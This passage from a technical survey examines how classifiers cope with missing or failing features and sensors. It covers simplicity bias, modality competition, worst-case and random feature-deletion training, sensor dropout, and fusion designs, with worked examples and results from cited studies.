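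Pezeshki and colleagues then penalised large scores instead of large weights, which keeps margins small and stops gradients from shrinking to near zero. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because they tuned the penalty using the test conditions. The new network had still learned the colour rule, and it did as badly as the standard one on coloured images with no digit. But it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

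### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation favours the feature a network learns fastest, which is not necessarily the most accurate one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by giving networks features of different complexity. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. Their simple feature was positive for one class and negative for the other. A complex feature had five bands of values that alternated between the classes.

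Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. Shuffling the simple feature between examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features did not affect how well the networks separated the classes. Networks retrained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the entire loss was avoidable. The redundant features did not protect the original networks, because those networks relied only on the simple one.

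The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when complex features would make it more accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still ignored the complex features and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They scored 98% or higher on the training data, which suggests that they memorised many of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify. L2 penalties, randomly switching off units and combining several networks did not eliminate this bias toward simple features.

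These tasks are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier work used partly synthetic data because "feature" is hard to define on real data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias for images in which texture determines the class. Networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the fine detail predicted the class better. They could learn the fine detail once the coarse patterns were removed from the training set.

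Other recent work shows that the bias can be reduced. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) again used images that combine digits and photographs. A standard network did no better than chance on the photographs. Changing its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, made it rely more on them, but it was still less accurate on photographs than a network trained without competing digits. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also got networks to extract more information from the photographs by constraining their weights over several rounds of training. In language modelling, however, several related methods for making networks learn different features did no better than an ordinary group of independently trained networks.

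The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs

$$L + N D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the number of extra bits per example due to the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a simple rule has $L=100$ and $D=0.5$, and a complex one has $L=1{,}000$ and $D=0.1$. The simple rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the complex one is cheaper beyond that.

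Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with colours and small watermarks. The training-set sizes at which it predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with those at which networks switched, although the networks changed over gradually. More data isn't always safer, because with enough examples the networks abandoned the digit's shape for watermarks that predicted the label better in training but were specific to the training conditions. The theory also helps explain Shah and colleagues' results. If a simple and a complex feature both predict perfectly, $D$ is zero for both, so more data never favours the complex one. If the simple feature is noisy, a large enough training set should eventually make the complex one worth learning.

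### Competition between sources

A network that combines text and images usually has two encoders, subnetworks that each turn one kind of raw input into a list of numbers, followed by a shared final stage. Both encoders train on the same loss, so the same shrinking factor applies to them. If the text alone produces large margins, the image encoder may stop improving before it becomes as good as it would have if trained alone. Researchers call this modality competition.

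Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026), in *When More Modalities Hurt*, suspected it in a classifier for truck engine faults. They had 885 cases in five classes, each with a technician's written complaint, sensor readings and fault codes from the truck's computer. These are the average accuracies over five train-test splits:

| Inputs | Plain training | With modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.3% | – |
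| Text and sensors | 64.4% | not tested |
| Text and fault codes | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| All three | 67.2% | 67.9% |

Plain fusion didn't reliably beat text alone. Modality dropout, which randomly removes whole sources during training, gave the best result, but its 3.5-point lead over text alone is not statistically significant ($p=0.21$). Most of that lead comes from adding the fault codes, since plain training with text and codes already scores 67.9%.

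This is weak evidence for competition, because the sensors may have had little to add. More than 80% of their values were missing, and the network compressed the rest to five summary numbers. A classifier that always named the most common class, intake and exhaust faults, would score 41.5% and catch every fault in that class. Sensors alone scored 47.0% and caught 93% of intake and exhaust faults, the figure Zafar and colleagues emphasise. The clearest gain was on fuel-system faults, where text alone caught 15% and text with codes and modality dropout caught 38%, but that class has only 60 cases. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a source fails in service.

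#### Dependencies that outlast the missing source

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* did test this. Its 27 combinations of model and task include all three scores needed to separate the information lost from the avoidable loss. These are four of them, in F1 points:

| Model and task | Text and images | Images removed after training | Trained on text only | Information lost | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
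| Cross-attention, sentence and picture | 86.64 | 66.35 | 81.85 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Joined encodings, sentence and picture | 86.22 | 73.04 | 81.84 | 4.38 | 8.80 |
| Averaged encodings, sentence and picture | 76.62 | 74.15 | 76.52 | 0.10 | 2.37 |
| Joined encodings, chest X-rays | 86.41 | 80.70 | 81.94 | 4.47 | 1.24 |

The avoidable loss averaged 3.31 points over all 27 combinations, or 70% of the total. It averaged 6.9 points on the sentence-and-picture task, which asks whether a sentence agrees with or contradicts a picture, and 1.5 on the other two tasks. Cross-attention, a design in which the network's processing of each source depends on the other, had the largest avoidable loss.

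The paper attributes the extra loss to dependencies between sources that form during joint training. For each layer, it finds the input directions to which the joint network and the text-only network respond most strongly, then measures the angle between the two networks' directions. Larger angles in the layers where text and images interact correlated with larger total losses ($r=0.91$ after rescaling within each model family).

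That is only a correlation, but an experiment supports it. Rotating one layer of the cross-attention model towards its text-only counterpart raised F1 without images from 66.35 to 74.41. That recovered about half of the avoidable loss, and F1 with images barely changed. The same edit did not help BLIP-2, a larger model that combines vision and language, so the dependency isn't always confined to one layer.

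Some of the loss may have other causes. The networks were not trained on empty images, so the fill value may have caused errors. The wording also seems to give the answer away often, since the text-only score was 81.85 on a question about pictures. A network that compares the sentence with the picture gains less from learning those verbal cues. But the pattern also appeared on a multiple-choice task about images, where accuracy was 50.8% with images, 38.9% after removing them and 47.2% for a model trained on text alone.

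Competition doesn't seem to explain the whole loss either. OGM-GE, a method that balances how fast the encoders learn, gave lower F1 than ordinary training in all nine combinations tested, with or without images. The method had to be adapted to some of these designs, so this isn't a decisive test.

### The price of spreading the weight

If the best feature never fails, relying on it can be the right choice. The simplicity bias may also help a classifier on new data by keeping it from fitting accidental patterns. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work that links the bias to good performance on new data. In Marty and colleagues' experiments, the bias kept networks trained on moderate amounts of data from relying on the watermarks.

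Spreading the weight across several features helps protect a classifier when one of them fails, but it can lower average accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Adding a penalty on large scores raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, but reduced average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

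Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often the feature fails. If the insured classifier scores $c$ points lower on intact inputs and $g$ points higher under the fault, it does better overall when the fault affects more than a share

$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

of inputs. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* gives figures for networks trained both with and without images. The cross-attention model lost 0.94 F1 points on complete inputs and gained 13.57 without images. Treating F1 like accuracy, the training pays off if images are missing more than about 6% of the time. The model that averages its encodings lost 1.40 points and gained only 2.16, so images would have to be missing about 39% of the time.

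## Training a classifier to work without any one feature

Training a network both with and without images slightly lowers its performance on complete inputs but improves its results when the images are missing. Several other training methods make a similar tradeoff by deleting features during training, so that a classifier can't reach a low loss by relying on just one. Some assume an adversary picks the most harmful deletions, while others delete features at random.

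### Assuming the worst deletion

In 2006, Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers for the worst case. They assume that an adversary sets $K$ features of each training example to zero, choosing the ones that most increase the hinge loss. This loss is $\max(0, 1-ys)$, which falls to zero once the margin $ys$ reaches 1.

Feature $j$ contributes $y\,w_jx_j$ to the margin, and deleting it removes exactly that amount. The adversary therefore deletes the $K$ largest contributions. Write $h_i$ for their sum in example $i$. Training then minimises

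$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i\sum_j w_jx_{ij} + h_i\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets how much errors count against it.

The difficulty is that $h_i$ is itself a maximum, which changes whenever the weights do. Globerson and Roweis replace it with an equivalent minimum:

$$h_i = \min_{z,\;v_j \ge 0}\; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{with } z + v_j \ge y_iw_jx_{ij} \text{ for every } j$$

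Here $z$ is a cut-off, and $v_j$ is the amount by which contribution $j$ exceeds it. With $K=2$ and contributions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. This is the sum of the two largest contributions, and no other cut-off gives a smaller total. The whole problem is now a single minimisation that a standard solver can handle.

Suppose $K=1$ and a site logs four features. A typical visit by program A has a rescaled gap of 2 and a value of 1 on each of the other three features, and a typical visit by program B has the same values with the opposite signs. Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that give a margin of 1, while worst-case training finds the smallest weights that keep that margin after the largest contribution is removed.

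| Training | Weight of gap | Weight of each other feature | Contribution of gap | Contribution of each other feature | Margin without gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case, $K=1$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

When the gap is deleted, the other three features must supply the whole margin of 1, and with the smallest weights that achieve this, each contributes a third. If the gap contributed less than a third, the adversary would delete one of the others instead and leave a margin below 1. If it contributed more, the penalty would increase for no benefit. All four features therefore contribute equally, and the gap, as the strongest feature, gets half the weight of each of the others.

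In Globerson and Roweis's 20-feature example, the error of a classifier trained with $K=1$ stayed roughly constant as the strong feature went missing more often. They also trained classifiers to separate pairs of easily confused digits, using 50 images of each digit, and then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. Error rose more slowly with the number of deleted pixels than it did with ordinary training. $K=25$ worked well for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, because 50 random deletions do less harm than 50 chosen ones. They tuned both methods on images with the same number of missing pixels, in effect assuming that the builder knows how many will go missing.

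Globerson and Roweis's adversary can delete a different feature from every example, whereas a broken sensor removes the same feature from all of them. They also describe this milder case, but handling it requires checking every possible set of $K$ features, which is impractical for the values of around 10 that they often needed. The check would be easy for the website classifier, which has 41 features and therefore only 41 sets to check when $K=1$.

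### An adversary with a budget

Some features are harder to break than others. Dekel and colleagues therefore give each feature a value $v_j$ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most $N$. Let $V(J)$ be the total value of a surviving set $J$, and let $P$ be the value of all the features minus $N$, the least that can survive. For every training example and every set $J$ that the adversary could leave, they require

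$$y_i\Bigl(b + \sum_{j \in J} w_jx_{ij}\Bigr) \ge \frac{V(J)}{P} - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0, \qquad |w_j| \le C$$

Training minimises the average shortfall $\xi_i$. The required margin is 1 when the adversary uses the whole budget and higher when more features remain. In the four-feature example, where each feature has a value of 1 and the budget is 1, the required margin is 1 with three features and 4/3 with all four. The worst-case weights in the table meet both requirements exactly.

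This is a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. With 41 features of value 1 and a budget of 3, it has 11,522 constraints for every training example. Dekel and colleagues shrink it by letting the adversary delete fractions of features. The worst fractional deletion needs at most one partly deleted feature, so it stays close to a deletion of whole features. The new program grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. It gives the same answer as the original if every value is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number.

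The cap on each weight also forces training to use more features once one feature's weight reaches the limit, which an L2 penalty does not do. Dekel and colleagues tested this with 20 ordinary features and two perfect copies of the label. They had flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so the ordinary features alone could reduce the error only to about 20%. Removing one copy did no harm even to an ordinary classifier. Removing both raised its error to 47.7%, compared with 22% for a classifier trained to withstand the deletion of both copies.

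The values need to be chosen carefully, because a high value protects a feature by making its deletion use up more of the budget. In their tests on real data, Dekel and colleagues gave informative features higher values. When they gave every pixel of the handwritten digits the same value instead, even a small budget badly damaged the accuracy of all the classifiers, including their own. They suggest that a builder could use more fault-tolerant sensors for the important pixels. Without such sensors, a feature's value should reflect how hard it is to break, regardless of how useful it is.

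#### The online version

The linear program needed a server with 16 GB of memory for the digits, so Dekel and colleagues also developed a method that processes one example at a time. The adversary hides the most harmful set of features that the budget allows. If the remaining margin is too small, the method adjusts only the weights of the visible features:

$$w_j \leftarrow \text{clip}\bigl(w_j + \tau\,y\,x_j,\; -C,\; C\bigr)$$

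Here $\tau$ is a small step size, and "clip" keeps the weight between $-C$ and $C$. The final classifier uses the average of the weights over the run. In the four-feature example, the gap's contribution grows fastest at first. Once it passes a third, the adversary hides the gap, so the gap's weight stops growing while the other weights catch up.

The linear program tended to do better when features were missing, while the online method tended to do better when noise replaced them. Both beat ordinary training in every test on real data except one. In that test, the data had only ten features, noise replaced some of them, and all the methods did about equally well. The two methods beat Globerson and Roweis's method on the digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, but not on the spam and breast-cancer data, where the features are less redundant.

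Training against deletion gives some protection against noise as well. Suppose independent noise between −1 and 1, with mean zero, replaces up to $N$ features of value 1. Dekel and colleagues prove that the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ for any input whose surviving features give a margin above

$$C\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

For $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, this margin is 4.2 for three noisy features and 13.4 for thirty. Ten times as many noisy features require only about three times the margin, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors don't cancel this way if a broken clock puts the same error into every timing feature.

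### Deleting features at random

Feature dropout replaces the adversary with chance. Each time training uses an example, it sets each feature to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving values by $1-p$. The division keeps the average of the altered feature $\tilde{x}_j$ equal to $x_j$. The average of its square is $x_j^2/(1-p)$, so its variance is

$$\frac{x_j^2}{1-p} - x_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x_j^2$$

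Now take the squared loss, $(y - \sum w_j\tilde{x}_j)^2$. Its average is the squared error of the average score plus the variance of the score. The deletions are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - \sum_j w_j\tilde{x}_j\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \bigl(y - \sum_j w_jx_j\bigr)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Randomly deleting features during training is equivalent, on average, to penalizing their squared contributions. The penalty is multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. This factor is 0.25 at a rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

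Suppose two features are identical, with the same value $x$ and weights that add up to $W$. The first term depends only on $W$, and the penalty is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,x^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x^2\,\frac{W^2 + (w_1-w_2)^2}{2}$$

This is smallest when the weights are equal, and twice as large when one copy has all the weight. Unlike the L2 penalty, the dropout penalty depends on $w_jx_j$, so both copies contribute equally even if their units differ.

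The penalty lowers accuracy when features work only in combination. In the earlier example where the page-loading time has a standard deviation of 3, the classifier needs to subtract that time from the gap before the next click. Under dropout with squared loss, the best weights subtract only a share $1-p$ of the loading time, which leaves a share $p$ of its noise in the score. At a dropout rate of 0.2, accuracy on intact data falls from nearly 100% to 95%. If the loading time goes missing, accuracy is 63% with or without dropout, so dropout gives no protection against that failure.

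#### Averaging over every deletion

Forty-one features have about 2.2 trillion possible deletion patterns, and ordinary dropout samples only a few of them. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, showed how to average over all of them without sampling. For the squared loss, the formula above is already the exact average. For the exponential loss, $e^{-ys}$, the average is a product with one factor per feature:

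$$\prod_j \Bigl[\,p + (1-p)\,e^{-y\,w_jx_j/(1-p)}\Bigr]$$

However large a feature's contribution becomes, its factor can't fall below $p$. When $p$ is 0.2, one feature alone can't cut the loss below a fifth of its starting value, and two can't cut it below a twenty-fifth. A strong feature that gets an example right therefore no longer shrinks the other features' gradients to nearly zero. In ordinary training, that shrinking is one way weight becomes concentrated.

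The logistic and hinge losses have no such exact formula. Van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead for the logistic loss. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, solve a series of weighted squared-error problems for the hinge loss.

Randomly deleting features during training can improve accuracy even when no features are missing at test time. On Amazon product reviews, van der Maaten and colleagues cut the error on intact test data by up to 22%. The best deletion rates were between 0.8 and 0.9, and error rose sharply at higher rates. They suggest that few words in a review reveal whether it is positive, so heavy deletion makes the classifier less sensitive to the other words. The best rates were lower, between 0.15 and 0.4, for recognising the boundaries of coding regions in DNA.

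Van der Maaten and colleagues also tried adding corrupted copies of the examples to the training set. Error fell as the number of copies grew, but the exact average gave the lowest error. Training on copies takes longer, but they can be used with any kind of classifier, including decision trees. A site with six raw sources could train on its original sessions plus six copies of them, each with one source set to the value the logger records when that source fails. The researchers tested copies only with a linear classifier, so a site using trees would need to measure the benefit.

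### Dropping whole sources from a neural network

In a neural network, training usually drops whole sensors or modalities. For each example, it draws a mask with one entry per source, 1 to keep the source and 0 to drop it, and multiplies all of the source's values by that entry. Sensor dropout often doesn't divide the surviving values by $1-p$. This matches a real fault, because the remaining sensors don't produce larger readings when one fails.

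Features that come from the same source have to be masked together. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier has 15 timing features that depend on the same clock. If each were masked separately at a rate of 0.2, all 15 would be deleted together about once in 30 billion examples, so training would almost never include a clock failure. A single mask entry for all 15 would simulate a clock failure in about one example in five. Worst-case training needs the same change, so that the adversary deletes whole sources instead of single features.

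Many designs keep at least one source on, because a network can learn only how common each class is from an example with no inputs. This matters most when there are few sources. With two sources, each dropped at a rate of 0.3, 9% of examples would otherwise be empty, compared with only about one in 390,000 with eight sources and a rate of 0.2.

If sources fail independently and the builder knows how often, the builder can train for the lowest average loss in service by removing each source from the training examples at the rate it fails. But a sensor that fails 1% of the time would then be missing from only 1% of the examples, which may be too few for the network to learn to do without it. A higher rate gives the network more examples of faults to learn from but may reduce its accuracy on intact inputs. The builder can train networks at several rates, test each on intact data and under each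 fault, and use the break-even formula from the previous section to weigh the accuracy lost on intact data against the accuracy gained under faults.

The fill value used in training must match the value that appears when a feature fails in service. Dropout that replaces features with their midpoints would not prepare a network for a logger that records a raw zero when it fails. The safest method is to mask the raw data and then process it as in service, so that error codes and derived features come out as they would after a real fault.

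#### Eight sensors

In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) tested sensor dropout on CEPHALON, a detector that judges whether a short eight-channel recording contains an event. The data came from seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and vibration sensors on machinery. During training, Kurosawa set each channel to zero with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one, and trained three simpler networks the same way. The table gives the AUC with all sensors working, with randomly chosen sensors set to zero, and with all sensors working but noise at about three times the power of the signal.

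| Network | Sensor dropout | Intact | Four lost | Seven lost | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | no | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| CEPHALON | yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small Transformer | yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

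With four sensors missing, dropout removed nearly all of CEPHALON's performance loss, so at least 0.241 of the original loss was avoidable. With seven missing, dropout barely helped. Kurosawa calls that condition nearly degenerate for every model, but two simpler networks still reached an AUC of about 0.75, so the one remaining sensor evidently carries enough information for that score.

The masks may explain part of this. At a rate of 0.2, about one training example in 22 lacks exactly four sensors, but only about one in 12,000 lacks seven, which is fewer than two examples in each pass through the roughly 20,000 training recordings. A builder who expects such heavy losses could draw the number of missing sensors uniformly at random from zero to seven, then choose which to drop. The rarity of such examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the simpler networks trained with the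 same masks.

More surprisingly, sensor dropout also helped with weak signals. It raised CEPHALON's AUC under strong noise from 0.603 to 0.899, although training included missing sensors and no added noise. Kurosawa suggests that noise disrupts a network less when the network doesn't rely heavily on any one channel. But the two convolutional networks had the same training and fell to chance under strong noise, even though they coped best with missing sensors. Dropout was essential to CEPHALON's resistance to noise, but it evidently works only together with something else in the design. CEPHALON's eight parallel branches and three output stages account for little of the difference, since running it with just one of each still gave an AUC of 0.853.

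Kurosawa compared only CEPHALON with and without dropout, so it is unclear how much dropout helped the simpler networks. On intact data, CEPHALON's AUC was 1.000 both with and without dropout, but the task is so easy that this could hide a small loss in performance from dropout.

#### PULSE

A harder task gave smaller gains. Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, recorded volunteers doing everyday jobs such as packing luggage and clearing a table. They trained a Transformer to recognise which of eight jobs a recording shows, using motion capture, muscle activity, eye tracking and wearable motion sensors. One version had modality dropout at a rate of 0.3. They tested both versions on people who were not in the training data. These are the macro-F1 scores, where guessing would give about 0.12:

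| Sources available | No dropout | Dropout | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.460 | 0.480 | +0.019 | 0.306 |
| All but motion capture | 0.282 | 0.338 | +0.056 | 0.040 |
| All but muscle activity | 0.469 | 0.466 | −0.003 | 0.776 |
| All but eye tracking | 0.452 | 0.453 | +0.001 | 0.975 |
| All but motion sensors | 0.364 | 0.438 | +0.074 | 0.093 |
| Motion capture only | 0.347 | 0.394 | +0.047 | 0.189 |
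| Muscle activity only | 0.115 | 0.153 | +0.038 | 0.036 |
| Motion sensors only | 0.271 | 0.318 | +0.047 | 0.153 |

Only two of the eight differences are statistically significant, and in one of those cases the network still does barely better than guessing. Even if dropout did nothing, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Still, the largest gains came where the network had lost a useful source, as we would expect if dropout works. When Liang and colleagues added finger pressure as a fifth source, dropout raised the score in all ten conditions. The largest gain was again for missing motion capture, from 0.275 to 0.374.

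Dropout showed no sign of lowering scores on complete inputs, but scores varied too much between groups of volunteers to rule out a small drop. Separate experiments provide rough retrained baselines. A Transformer trained only on the motion sensors scored 0.332, so dropout recovered most of the avoidable loss in that condition. One trained only on muscle activity scored 0.202, so dropout recovered only about half of the avoidable loss there.

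Liang and colleagues rescaled every channel so that its mean in the training data was zero, then replaced missing sources with zeros. Each missing source therefore looked like a constant average reading in both training and testing. The test doesn't show how either version would handle a stuck or noisy sensor.

### Protecting the average or the worst case

The four-feature example can show how the methods differ if we assume that individual visits vary independently around the typical values with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training gives the gap twice the weight of each of the other features. With squared loss, dropout reduces this ratio to 1.33 at a rate of 0.2 and to 1 at 0.5. The worst-case weights found earlier for typical visits have a ratio of 0.5. The table gives each classifier's accuracy when the gap is at its midpoint and when noise of variance 1 replaces one feature.

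| Training | Intact | Gap at midpoint | Noise replaces gap | Noise replaces another feature | Average of the four noise faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Dropout, rate 0.2 | 99.5% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 99.4% | 95.8% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Worst-case, $K=1$ | 98.7% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

None of the methods helps when the gap is missing and the site fills in its midpoint, because all four classifiers already give the three surviving features equal weights, which is the best choice. Training with deletions helps with missing values when ordinary training would give the surviving features poor weights, as it evidently did in CEPHALON.

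The methods differ when noise replaces the missing feature. Dropout gives the best average accuracy over the four noise faults and lowers accuracy on intact data by at most 0.2 points. Worst-case training lowers accuracy on intact data by 0.9 points but makes all four faults equally harmful, so the worst result is 95.2% instead of 87.2%. Its average over the four faults is lower than ordinary training's because it gives up accuracy under three mild faults to limit the damage from one severe fault.

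Van der Maaten et al. and Chen et al. both argue for training on the average case, because the worst case rarely occurs in practice. Their argument is good when faults are accidents, and random deletion is also simpler to run. It fails when someone can choose which feature to fake, or when a single bad fault would be unacceptable however rare. Classifiers trained for the worst case can also perform well on ordinary faults. In earlier tests, Dekel et al. trained classifiers on only 50 examples and then deleted features at random. Their worst-case method clearly beat ordinary training on both spam and handwritten digits.

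## What sensor-fusion experiments show about losing a source

Kurosawa's four networks were trained with the same sensor dropout but performed very differently when most of their sensors were missing. Evidently, how a network combines its sources matters as well as how it is trained. Five designs are common, and they handle a missing source differently.

### One missing sensor in five designs

Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. The lidar has just stopped working, and the car's computer has to determine whether there is a vehicle ahead.

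Early fusion stacks the raw inputs and feeds them to one network. Suppose each sensor's input is 1 if it registers the vehicle and 0 if it doesn't, and a unit in the first layer computes max(0, camera + 2 × lidar − 2). With both sensors working, the unit outputs 1. If the lidar fails and its input drops to 0, the unit outputs 0, as it would for an empty road, even though the camera still registers the vehicle. The network can then use the camera's input only if training has also produced units that respond to the camera alone.

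Late fusion gives each sensor its own network and combines the results at the end, for example by averaging probabilities. Suppose the camera network gives a 0.70 probability that a vehicle is present, the lidar network 0.90 and the radar network 0.65. The average is 0.75. If the lidar fails, the system can average the other two and still detect the vehicle at 0.68. But if it feeds zeros to the lidar network, that network may output 0.05, as it would for an empty road. The average then drops to 0.47, and the system misses the vehicle. Some systems described as late fusion combine the networks' internal features instead of their probabilities, so the final classifier still receives features from the lidar network when the lidar is blank.

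Cross-attention compares each part of one source with the parts of the others and takes a weighted average of them. An item with relevance score $a_j$ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for the lidar, 1 for the camera and 0 for the radar. The lidar gets 67% of the weight, the camera 24% and the radar 9%. If the system masks the lidar, leaving it out of the sum, the camera's share rises to 73% and the radar's to 27%. If the system instead replaces the lidar's data with zeros and doesn't mask it, the lidar's score typically becomes 0, so 21% of the weight still goes to an empty input.

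Gating multiplies each source by a weight that a small subnetwork computes from the current input. If the weights are 0.7 for the lidar, 0.2 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar, a gate that receives a "lidar missing" flag can set the lidar weight to 0 and rescale the others to 0.67 and 0.33. Without a flag, the gate has to infer the fault from the features.

A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses which to use for each input. One expert might use only the camera and another all three sensors. The system still works when the lidar fails if the router switches to the camera expert and that expert performs well enough alone.

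### MuteBench

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared six fusion models on nine sets of medical and wearable-sensor data. They removed either whole channels or stretches of time within each channel, at rates of 20% and 50%, and repeated every run three times. The models fall into three families. Channel-independent models process each channel separately, shared-specific models split each source's features into a common part and a unique part, and the third family uses mixtures of experts. This is how much AUC each family lost on five of the datasets when half the channels were missing:

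| Dataset | Channels | Channel-independent | Shared-specific | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional state (WESAD) | 2 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Sleep stages (Sleep-EDF) | 5 | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.089 |
| Heart recordings (PTB-XL) | 12 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Body movement (HAR-UP) | 30 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.096 |
| Intensive care (Challenge-2012) | 42 | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.113 |

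When whole channels were missing, the mixture-of-experts family lost the most in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and rate. Both exceptions were on WESAD, which has only two channels.

These losses are smaller than they would be for a classifier trained with every channel present, because Zheng and colleagues removed channels from the training data in the same way as from the test data. In one experiment, though, they removed channels only at test time, after moving models from one collection of heart recordings to another. The mixture-of-experts model again lost the most, 0.070, compared with 0.033 for the channel-independent model and 0.014 for the shared-specific one.

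Maestro, a mixture of experts, still had the highest average AUC of the six models when data was missing, 0.825, because it started from 0.856 with complete data. The shared-specific model lost only 0.012 on average but ended at 0.787. The model families also overlap, since one of the two channel-independent models contains a mixture of experts.

The number of parameters explained little of the variation in Zheng and colleagues' results. After they accounted for the dataset and the type of fault, the model's family explained another 7.0% of the variation. Adding parameter count explained another 3.2%, but it explained nothing more when they left out FuseMoE, by far the largest model.

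In a control experiment, one model from each family was retrained at a similar size on WESAD and PTB-XL. The mixture-of-experts model had the lowest AUC with half the data missing, but it also started lowest. Averaged over the two datasets and both kinds of missing data, its AUC fell by 0.020, compared with 0.039 for the shared-specific model and 0.046 for the channel-independent one. The control supports the ranking by final AUC but reverses the ranking by drop in AUC, mainly because WESAD makes up half of the average.

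Losing whole channels did more damage than losing stretches of time on seven of the nine datasets. On PTB-XL, Zheng and colleagues filled in the missing data with a generative model that reconstructs each heart signal from the rest of that signal. This raised AUC by up to 0.038 when stretches were missing. When a whole signal was missing, the model had no data from that signal to use, and AUC was 0.006 to 0.028 lower than with zeros filled in.

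### Nineteen sensors

In *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification*, Mena, Ienco and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as sources disappear one after another. They used recordings from 19 sensors on people's bodies to recognise five activities, such as cleaning up or making a sandwich. Their FullCo method trains a classifier for each sensor to match both the true label and the average prediction of all 19 classifiers. In use, it averages the predictions of the classifiers whose sensors are available.

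FullCo's F1 score was 79.0 with every sensor, 78.7 with one missing and 56.4 with only one left. Across the methods tested, performance barely fell until about five sensors were missing, then fell faster.

The normal model from earlier shows how redundancy produces this shape. Suppose each sensor's reading lies on average $m$ standard deviations on the correct side of the midpoint, and the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $k$ sensors reduces the independent part of the errors but leaves the shared part, so accuracy is

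$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}}\right)$$

With $m=0.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, this gives:

| Sensors working | 19 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.1% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 69.1% |

Losing the first five sensors lowers accuracy by about half a point, because most of the error is already shared between sensors and the remaining 14 average out most of the rest. Going from four sensors to one lowers it by over 7 points. The shared error also limits accuracy when every sensor works, so even an unlimited number of such sensors would reach only 81.9%.

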